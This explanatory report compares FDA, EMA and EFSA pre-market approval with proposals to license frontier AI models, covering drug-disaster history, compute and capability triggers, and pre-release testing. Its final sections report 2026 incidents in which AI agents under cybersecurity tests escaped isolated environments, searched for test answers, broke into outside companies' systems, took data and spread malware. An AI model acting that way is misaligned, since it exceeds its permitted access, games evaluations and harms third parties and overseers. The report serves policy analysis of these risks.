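# Pre-market safety assessment: what the FDA, EMA and EFSA can teach AI regulation

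## What pre-market approval is and how the FDA, EMA and EFSA came to do it

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a public authority has examined evidence about it and given permission. Most governments apply this rule to medicines, and many apply it to some food ingredients, pesticides and medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the authority for medicines and most food. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food. Both advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, which makes the legal decision. Since about 2016, and much more often since 2023, lawyers, AI researchers and legislators have asked whether the most capable AI models should go through a similar process.

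*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, Harvard University, 2024) defines "approval regulation" by two elements that must occur together. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow that step. Requiring a shop to pay a fee or file a form before it opens does not meet this definition, because it involves no tests. Requiring tests is not enough either if the government has no power to act on the results.

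Carpenter and Ezell insist on combining required trials with a licensing decision because each strengthens the other. Companies run trials the way the regulator prescribes because they need the results to get a licence. The regulator usually sets a stricter standard than companies would set for themselves, so they test more. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments, and only a small part from the official decision. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so a firm with one medicine on the market will soon bring another to the same officials and has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

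Governments have other tools besides approval. A notification duty requires a company to give the government information, such as test results, but leaves the company free to go ahead. A technical standard describes how to build or test a product, and a law can require companies to follow it without officials judging each product. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders the company to pay the people it injured. Carpenter and Ezell observe that in many fields approval regulation operates alongside these other tools, with some friction.

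### Who has to prove what

Pre-market approval moves the burden of proof from the government to the company. The first general US food and drug law, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, put that burden on the government. Its chemists could analyse products already on sale, and its lawyers then had to prove in court that the maker had adulterated or mislabelled them. *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* (Janssen, 1981), by the FDA's historian, explains that a 1912 amendment against false cures required prosecutors to prove that the seller intended to defraud customers, so a seller could escape by showing that he believed in his remedy. In the 1930s the agency exhibited products that the law had failed to stop. According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, they included Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, and Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users.

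Under approval regulation, the company must prove that its product is safe, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is harmful. This matters most when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, because an untested product would stay on sale if the government had to prove harm first. Requiring approval keeps such products off the market, including good ones whose makers don't yet have the evidence.

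### Two drug disasters and the American law

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. Doctors had safely used the drug for some time, as tablets and powder, to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally found in antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", and that more than 100 people in 15 states died of it in September and October, many of them children with sore throats.

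The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The agency could seize the drug only because it was misbranded, since the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. Ballentine points out that the FDA would have had no authority to recover it if Massengill had called it a "solution".

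The case is a strong argument for testing before sale, because a few simple animal experiments would have exposed the poison, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for years. The deaths prompted Congress to pass it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a medical history of the episode, credits the law with changing the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluates new ones.

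A weakness of the 1938 Act was that a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing within 60 days of receiving its application. The FDA's *Part III*, the next chapter of the same history, reports that companies had filed about 13,000 new drug applications by 1962. When the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined the agency in 1960, she was one of seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed all new drug applications, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) by the Washington public broadcaster WETA.

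One of Kelsey's first files was for Kevadon, a sedative containing thalidomide that the William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell. As the 60 days ran out, she asked Merrell for better evidence. According to WETA, she thought the company had not proved that the drug was safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe. Merrell kept sending material, and Kelsey kept finding it inadequate. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant had been born with shortened or missing limbs. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the United States had 17 such births, because Merrell had already given the drug to 1,200 physicians without the FDA's knowledge.

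Kelsey blocked thalidomide using the FDA's 1938 powers, so the older safety rule worked in this case, but it depended heavily on one reviewer meeting a deadline. The Drug Amendments of 1962, which President John F. Kennedy signed on 10 October that year, ended approval by default. A company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug, and the agency had 180 days to grant or refuse approval.

The amendments also made companies prove that a drug works. This requirement came from a wider reform effort rather than from the danger of thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun that effort in 1959 with hearings on drug prices and extravagant advertising, and the thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass his bill without a dissenting vote. Janssen explains that the requirement rests on the idea that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. A useless medicine exposes the patient to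 side effects for no benefit and may take the place of a treatment that works. Companies now had to supply "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies by qualified experts, on subjects who had given informed consent. Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. The FDA eventually concluded that about a third of them were ineffective.

### Europe's medicines law and its food authority

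In Europe, thalidomide went on general sale in West Germany, Britain and other countries. Several of them set up licensing agencies afterwards, and on 26 January 1965 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted its first medicines law, Directive 65/65. The European Commission's notice *2015 marks the 50th anniversary of pharmaceutical legislation in the EU* attributes much of the impetus to a determination that no company should ever again market a medicine without prior authorisation. The directive required evidence of quality, safety and efficacy for authorisation, three years after American law added its efficacy requirement. PharmTech's *Collaboration and Innovation in European Medicine Regulation* also describes a commercial motive, the fear that separate national rules would break up the young common market in medicines.

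National authorities still made the decisions, so a company that wanted to sell across the whole market had to apply to each country. The EMA opened in London in 1995 to coordinate the national authorities' work and to run a single procedure for the whole EU. It moved to Amsterdam in 2019, after Britain voted to leave the EU.

EFSA's origins lie in the spread of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") rather than in an untested product. BSE is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s via feed made from the remains of infected animals. British ministers told the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new and fatal human illness, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. A European Parliament inquiry the following year criticised both the British government and the Commission, which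 it accused of putting the beef market ahead of public health. People had lost faith in the officials who gave the scientific advice because their institutions were also looking after the trade.

To fix this, the EU separated the two jobs in Regulation 178/2002, adopted in January 2002. The regulation founded EFSA and made it responsible for risk assessment, the scientific estimate of a danger. The Commission and the member states kept responsibility for risk management, the political or legal decision about what to do. EFSA therefore took over the advisory half of approval systems, many of which already existed, such as the one for food additives.

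### One application through each agency

To sell a new heart drug in the United States, a company first tests it on animals and then, with the FDA's permission, on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and benefit in patients. The company submits the results and its manufacturing data in a new drug application, a very large file that European regulators call a dossier. The FDA's own physicians, chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians assess it, sometimes with non-binding advice from a committee of outside experts. The FDA itself then approves or refuses the drug.

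Under the EU's single procedure, a company sends its dossier to the EMA. The EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members come from the national regulators, then has up to 210 days of active assessment to judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The clock stops once or twice while the company answers questions, typically for three months and then for one, so the whole assessment lasts about a year, according to the EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. The committee's opinion has no legal force. The EMA's *Introduction to the assessment of medicines in the European Union* describes how the European Commission drafts a decision, consults a standing committee of member-state representatives on the draft, and then adopts it. National authorities still license many other medicines for their own markets.

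A new EU medicines law will change parts of this timetable. The European Parliament approved the law, Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649, on 25 November 2026, as the children's research network EPTRI reported in *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). It shortens the assessment from 210 days to 180 and reduces the number of EMA committees for human medicines from five to two. It enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it will apply only from December 2028, according to Europa Press's *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026).

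Now suppose the company wants to sell a protein from a fungus that Europeans had not eaten to any significant degree before May 1997. EU law classes this as a novel food. The company applies to the Commission, which checks the file and asks EFSA for an opinion. A panel of outside scientists has nine months, plus any time it spends waiting for more data, to assess whether the food is safe. The Commission then has seven months to put a draft authorisation to a vote by a committee of the member states. If the draft passes, the Commission adds the food to a public list, often with limits on its use.

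The FDA both assesses and decides, while in the EU one body assesses and another decides. The European arrangement shows that a country could have one institution make the technical judgement on an AI model and give another the power to refuse it, though people who call for an "FDA for AI" tend to assume the American arrangement. Neither arrangement determines how independent the assessors are of the companies whose evidence they read.

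### Most food needs no approval

Public authorities in the United States and the European Union do not approve all food before it is sold. A baker with a new loaf or a manufacturer with a new soup can start selling without a licence for the recipe, provided that the ingredients are lawful and the product meets general rules on safety, hygiene and labelling. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) notes that the FDA largely inspects food and does not generally act as a gatekeeper for it.

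Approval applies to particular substances in food. In the United States these rules date from three laws on pesticide residues (1954), food additives (1958) and colourings (1960). Their history is relevant to the AI debate because the regulator had fallen behind the technology. After the Second World War new chemicals were entering food faster than the FDA could study them, and in 1949 its commissioner, Paul Dunbar, took the problem to a congressman he knew. Congress made the manufacturers do the research, which in Janssen's view made an unmanageably large problem manageable. The 1958 law exempted ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, and for those the determination of safety does not have to come from the FDA. Janssen's statement that no substance could now legally enter the American food supply without a prior determination that it was safe is therefore true only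 in a loose sense.

### What a frontier model is and how it reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer (the company that makes the model) adjusts them by training it on text, images and other data until it can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Carpenter and Ezell add that such systems cost a great deal to develop, that people can use the same abilities for useful or harmful purposes, and that some of the risks fall on society as a whole. Unlike a heart drug, a model can leave its category without changing, because a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next.

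Developers release models in three main ways. They can run the model on their own computers and let people use it through a website or an app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. They can offer a programming interface, which lets other companies build the model into their own products while it stays on the developer's machines. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can still alter the model, block a user or switch the model off in the first two cases, but not once people have downloaded the weights. The FDA's inspectors recovered nearly all of Massengill's elixir by going from drugstore to drugstore, but nobody can do that with a file that thousands of people have copied. Developers also use new models inside the company, often before any release, which is called internal deployment.

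Many developers test a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release, which the field calls pre-deployment evaluation. Testers might examine whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people using it, and whether a persistent user can get round its refusals. The developer can run these tests itself or bring in an outside firm or a government institute. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, such testing becomes approval regulation only when a regulator requires it and can stop the release based on the results.

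### Where the phrase "FDA for AI" came from

The comparison between AI regulation and the FDA predates ChatGPT. In March 2016 the American lawyer Andrew Tutt posted an article called "An FDA for Algorithms", which the *Administrative Law Review* published the following year. Tutt argued that criminal law and injury lawsuits would not be enough to deal with the harms of increasingly complex algorithms, and proposed a specialist federal agency that could review dangerous algorithms before they reached the market.

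The idea reached a large audience on 16 May 2023, at a US Senate hearing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI at scale. Two days later, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a federal commission to oversee digital platforms, which one commentator described as a kind of FDA for automated content. Libertarian writers attacked the idea at once, and Carpenter takes their speed as perhaps the best evidence that people were seriously considering it.

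Other proposals followed within months, and they borrowed different things from the FDA. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework in September. In December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before Sale*, which drew on the FDA's oversight of the life sciences to propose rules for large AI models. The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee wanted only an AI counterpart to the FDA's database of side effects reported after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell complained that the debate relied on "vague metaphors", which were understandable early on but inadequate for writing policy.

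The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, began studying the FDA's example early in 2023, amid growing calls for scrutiny of AI before release. By July 2024 political momentum seemed to have faded, and the institute described enforcement of such scrutiny as a distant prospect. It still thought the FDA worth studying for lessons, though not as a road map. A month later, *Certified Safe* (2024) went further and urged governments to seriously consider approval regulation for frontier models, while listing considerable preparatory work they should pursue first.

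## Which products need approval, and which AI models would

American law classifies a product as a drug based on its intended use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug as an article intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, or one (other than food) intended to affect the structure or functions of the body. A seller's claims can therefore make a product a drug. In 2009 the FDA warned General Mills that it was selling Cheerios as an unapproved new drug, because the box claimed that the cereal could lower cholesterol by 4% in six weeks.

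The FDA approves a drug for specific uses, doses and groups of patients. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses, known as off-label uses, because the agency regulates the sale of medicines and leaves medical practice to the states. The company generally may not promote those uses. Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty in 2004 to promoting its epilepsy drug Neurontin for conditions such as bipolar disorder and migraine, and paid $430 million, although doctors could lawfully prescribe the drug for those conditions. The arrangement relies on a trained person to decide whether the product is suitable for each user.

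In the EU every medicine needs authorisation, and the type of medicine determines which authority grants it. Companies must use the EMA's centralised procedure for medicines made by genetic engineering and similar biotechnology, for gene and cell therapies, and for drugs against rare diseases. They must also use it for new active substances that treat HIV, cancer, diabetes, or neurodegenerative, autoimmune and viral diseases. Companies may choose the procedure for other new active substances and for significant innovations, while many generic copies of old drugs go through national authorities.

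### How EU law sorts food

The EU treats a food as novel if people there did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, the day its first novel food law took effect. Chia seeds, which Mexicans had eaten for centuries, needed permission and got it in 2009. An old food made by a new process also counts as novel if the process significantly changes its composition. Since 2018 there has been a simpler route for foods with 25 years of safe use outside the EU. The company notifies the Commission and may go ahead unless EFSA or a member state raises a safety objection within four months. A cutoff date works for food because long use is some evidence of safety, but it would be a poor way to decide which AI models need approval, since every frontier model is new.

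EU law lists each permitted food additive, the kinds of food that may contain it and usually the maximum amount, and prohibits any other additive or use. Genetically modified crops need authorisation because of how breeders made them, even if the harvest looks ordinary. Each genetic modification needs its own authorisation, and a company with two authorised crops must apply for a new authorisation to combine their modifications by crossing them.

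Pesticides go through two levels of approval. The EU first approves the active substance, the chemical that kills the pest, after a scientific review that EFSA coordinates. National authorities then authorise each finished product that contains it, with its own solvents, concentration and instructions. A regulator could similarly approve an AI model and the services built on it separately.

### The exemption that let companies certify themselves

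The 1958 US exemption for substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) leaves a large gap in the approval of food additives. It suited ingredients like salt and vinegar, but it also let companies decide for themselves, with experts of their own choosing, that a new ingredient qualified. They did not have to tell the FDA, so nobody has an exact count of the substances they could use. *Navigating the U.S. Food Additive Regulatory Program* (Neltner et al., 2011) estimated that manufacturers could use more than 10,000 substances in food and had made about 1,000 safety decisions without reporting them to the agency. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had pointed out the gaps in the FDA's information in 2010, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

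In 2022 Daily Harvest recalled a frozen lentil dish containing tara flour, a powder made from the seeds of a South American tree, after customers fell ill, some with liver damage. The FDA received nearly 400 reports of illness but took until 2024 to conclude that tara flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the FDA to look into ending companies' ability to certify substances as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without notifying the agency. On 11 August 2026 the FDA published a proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), that would make companies submit a notice for each use of a GRAS substance, with seven exceptions. According to Holland & Knight, the FDA's reasons include inadequate safety analyses by companies and products that stayed on sale after the agency had stopped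 evaluating their notices.

Even so, the rule would not create an approval system. A company could sell a substance before submitting the notice and while the FDA reviews it, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* explains. For substances already in food, companies could at first use a short form without the supporting safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*. Lawyers also dispute whether the FDA can require notices at all. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* reports that the agency's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, presented the rule as within the agency's authority. Public comments close on 9 December 2026. If the FDA adopts the rule unchanged, companies will have about twenty months from its publication to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*.

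GRAS lets a company that wants to avoid review judge whether the review applies to it. An AI law could easily create the same conflict of interest, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.

### Training compute as the trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a conventional language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below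 the threshold, and a developer can contest the presumption.

The same Llama model falls below the threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier AI. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Neither law is approval regulation, but an approval law could use the same kind of threshold, and *Certified Safe* proposed one for this purpose.

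Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria it must consider. These include whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute does well on the first two, but outsiders have found it harder to measure. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high.

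A more serious weakness is that a law requiring approval only above 10^26 operations would have let some of 2026's most capable models through without review. According to an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the company's very largest ones could exceed the threshold.

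In 2024 *Certified Safe* raised the opposite concern, that a compute threshold might fail to filter out safe models. Both errors can occur at once. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, so a fixed amount of compute produces a stronger model each year. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the new Claude models, but it would also cover the 2024 Llama, which is now far behind the frontier. The technology department's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

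### Capability, company size and intended use

A law could instead cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, regardless of its compute. Some developers already set such capability thresholds for themselves, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They name in advance an ability that would create intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. In one test, novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

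This trigger tests for the danger directly and would catch a small but dangerous model. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, so a developer could train a model and use it internally before learning that it needed permission. If the developer also runs the test and interprets the result, the process resembles GRAS. A workable version would probably require a short screening test for many models, have an outsider check it, and reserve the full review for models that fail.

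Capability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step represents the same amount of change. This weakens the case for requiring approval above a certain overall capability score. It matters less when approval depends on a specific danger, because the regulator then needs to know only whether a model has passed a particular point.

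Another possible trigger for approval is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, does not affect it. Models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things, in that second stage, so a trigger based on loss alone would miss any danger it adds.

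Company size is the easiest of the four triggers to verify, because accountants already count revenue. SB 53 uses it alongside compute. According to the National Law Review, the law's most demanding duties fall on frontier model developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The higher threshold spares small firms, but a new company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it earns any revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also reports a concern that firms will restructure to stay under the revenue threshold or train models just below the compute threshold.

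One clear advantage of covering the company rather than its products on sale is that the rules can reach models it has not released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An approval rule that applied only at release would have come too late. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies which companies to cover as one of the first design choices for California. Official advice there now favours wider coverage. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's announcement (2026).

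Intended use, the FDA's trigger, suits AI sold for a particular job. The EU's AI Act uses it to class systems for purposes such as selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness as high-risk. It fits a general-purpose model poorly, because the developer intends the model for almost any use except the worst ones. A company could write "not for medical advice" in its terms while millions of people asked its chatbot about their symptoms. Nearly every use of such a model would be off-label, usually without a doctor involved. A trigger based on declared purpose would also miss the dangers that most concern supporters of an "FDA for AI", such as help with a biological weapon.

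### Which version is the product?

Whatever triggers an approval requirement, a regulator has to know what the requirement applies to. Suppose a developer trains a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. Next the developer connects it to a web browser and lets it run programs. Finally the developer publishes the fine-tuned weights, and a stranger trains a copy to stop refusing. This example uses invented amounts of compute but real legal thresholds.

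| Version | Training compute | Above a legal line? | Change in what it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 × 10^25 | EU only | Has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly |
| Fine-tuned version | 1.1 × 10^26 in total | EU and California | Answers questions and refuses dangerous requests |
| Same model with tools | No increase | EU and California, with or without tools | Can search the web and carry out tasks |
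| Stranger's altered copy | 10^21 added | The added training crosses neither | Answers requests that the original refused |

The fine-tuned version exceeds California's compute threshold because SB 53 counts the developer's later training together with the first run. Adding tools requires no training, so it does not raise the compute total, even though the tools may be what lets the model break into a network. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each "new or substantially modified" frontier model, and the developer is the first to judge whether adding tools is a substantial modification.

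In the Massengill case, the poison was the solvent, not the drug, which is a reason to treat the whole combination as the product. Modern drug regulators therefore approve a finished medicine, including its inactive ingredients, rather than an active ingredient for use in any mixture. The AI equivalent would be the fine-tuned model together with its tools and safeguards. Reviewing every combination from scratch would be impractical, since thousands of businesses connect the same model to their own software. Regulators could instead adapt the EU's two-level system for pesticides. One authority would examine the model once, with powerful tools attached, and a lighter review would cover the riskier services built on it.

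The stranger's copy is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, that would be about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly 37,000 times what the stranger used. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar rule. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned copy became a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning exceeded a set amount of compute and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the copy was a derivative, and the original developer was responsible for taking reasonable care that it would not cause catastrophic harm.

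SB 1047's approach gives the regulator someone to hold responsible. Critics objected that it made developers answer for the actions of people they could not control, but the original developer is the only party a regulator can stop before the weights are public. For an open-weight model, the product under review would therefore have to include the altered copies others could cheaply make from it, and the developer would have to test those before release.

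## Permission to experiment before approval

Thousands of people may take a new drug before the FDA decides whether its maker can sell it. To protect them, the law also requires the company to get permission before it tests the drug on people. Testing starts with cells and animals. According to Biotility, a University of Florida education programme, these studies are usually fairly small but must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. The company uses them to choose the first dose for humans.

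In the United States, the company then files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. Under the FDA's *SOPP 8201*, an internal procedure for biological medicines, the application takes effect 30 calendar days after the agency receives it unless the agency objects. Congress ended approval by default for drug sales in 1962, but a form of it remains for experiments. It is easier to defend for trials because they expose few people, who know they are taking part.

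The FDA can object by imposing a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), nobody may receive the drug in a proposed trial that is on hold. In a trial that has begun, the company must stop recruiting and should take current participants off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The agency tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold, except when patients face immediate and serious danger.

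An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. It judges whether the risks to volunteers are reasonable and whether the consent form explains them honestly. A trial may not begin until the IND is in effect, even if the committee has already approved it, according to *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*, a guide from Advarra, a company that runs such committees.

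Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months. About 70% of drugs go on to phase II, according to the study-guide publisher Achievable. Phase II involves up to several hundred patients and can last two years. TrialSearch's *What Are the Phases of Clinical Trials?* cites an FDA figure that 33% of drugs go on to phase III, which recruits 300 to 3,000 people. Together, these rates suggest that fewer than a quarter of the drugs that enter human trials reach phase III. Many fail because they work less well than researchers expected or have too many toxic side effects. Trials therefore expose more people to a drug only as evidence about it accumulates, and most bad drugs are dropped while few people are taking them.

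The EU has a similar system, but the countries where a company wants to run a trial decide whether to allow it, not the EMA. The company files one application through an EU portal, and each country does its own ethics review.

### The London trial that changed the first dose

On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, a contract research company gave six healthy young men an antibody called TGN1412. The German firm TeGenero had designed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, a type of immune cell. The British regulator and an ethics committee had allowed the trial. The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone could see how the first would react. Their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. All six became critically ill, and *Living in LALA land?*,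 a review of antibody engineering, reports that some suffered permanent injury.

The dose was 500 times lower than the highest dose that had caused no harm in monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses. But the antibody's target, a receptor called CD28, is distributed differently on human and monkey immune cells, so humans had a different kind of reaction and no safety margin calculated from monkeys was reliable. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, argues that a low-level release of cytokines in the monkeys should have prompted more caution, and that the developers had done too few laboratory tests on human cells.

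An expert group under Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations changed how companies run first-in-human trials. The EMA's later guideline called for tests on human tissue. For high-risk biological drugs, it also called for companies to base the first dose on the lowest dose expected to have any effect in a human. Companies had previously taken the dose that did no harm in animals and divided it by a safety factor. The guideline also called for sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug and doctors wait before treating the next.

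Requiring official permission did not prevent the disaster, because the regulator had read the same monkey data as the company. Sentinel dosing, in which one person receives the drug before the others, might well have limited the harm to one man. Longer experience doesn't remove the risk that animal studies will miss a danger. In a 1993 trial of the antiviral drug fialuridine, five patients died and two needed liver transplants, although studies in several animal species had not revealed the danger. Much of the protection in a trial comes from exposing few people at a time and being ready to stop.

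### AI models at work before release

An approval rule for AI that applied only at the point of sale would leave out everything the IND covers. In 2024 *Certified Safe* observed that any American company could legally train a model of any size without permission. It proposed a training authorisation. Before a large training run, the developer would give a regulator details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities would grow, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. The regulator would then monitor the training and agree with the developer on the tests the finished model had to pass.

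This is harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine it can't sell, so it has a strong reason to apply for approval. An AI developer can start using a model itself the day training ends. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the model carried out by itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. A developer that uses a model this way gets much of its value without needing a licence to sell it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main difficulties for any approval scheme.

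A rule that applies only at the point of sale could even make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that a model capable of taking over from humans would be dangerous inside the company, before its public release. If regulators held back only the public version, the gap between what developers had and what everyone else could examine would widen, and society would have less time to understand and react to the technology. The argument depends on how much models can speed up the research that produces their successors, and it is weaker against a rule aimed at misuse by customers. Still, it is a reason to begin review when a model is first used internally.

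### What happened in the 2026 break-ins

In 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) broke into outside organisations' systems while their developers were testing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the best-known case, the intrusion at Hugging Face, mainly to an internal research model and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. After leaving their isolated test environment, OpenAI's agents searched for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the research model and had since deactivated it.

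The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, after finding transcripts that its search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was still unreleased, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the finished model dates from February.

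| Developer | Model | Status of the model | What it did outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller part | Research model never meant for release; Sol a commercial model | Entered Hugging Face's systems and took some private data |
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Production model | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its data |
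| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Production model | Spread malicious software to 15 systems and entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Not intended for general release | Broke into a company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real |

All of these models were under test, and at least three were unreleased. Anthropic's four incidents occurred during its regular pre-release cybersecurity evaluations. Both companies had switched off or reduced the safeguards used in their products to measure the most the models could do. When OpenAI later ran its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, their tendency to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test fell more than 100-fold in some cases. A regulator who examined only the product for sale would have seen a much safer version than the one that did the damage.

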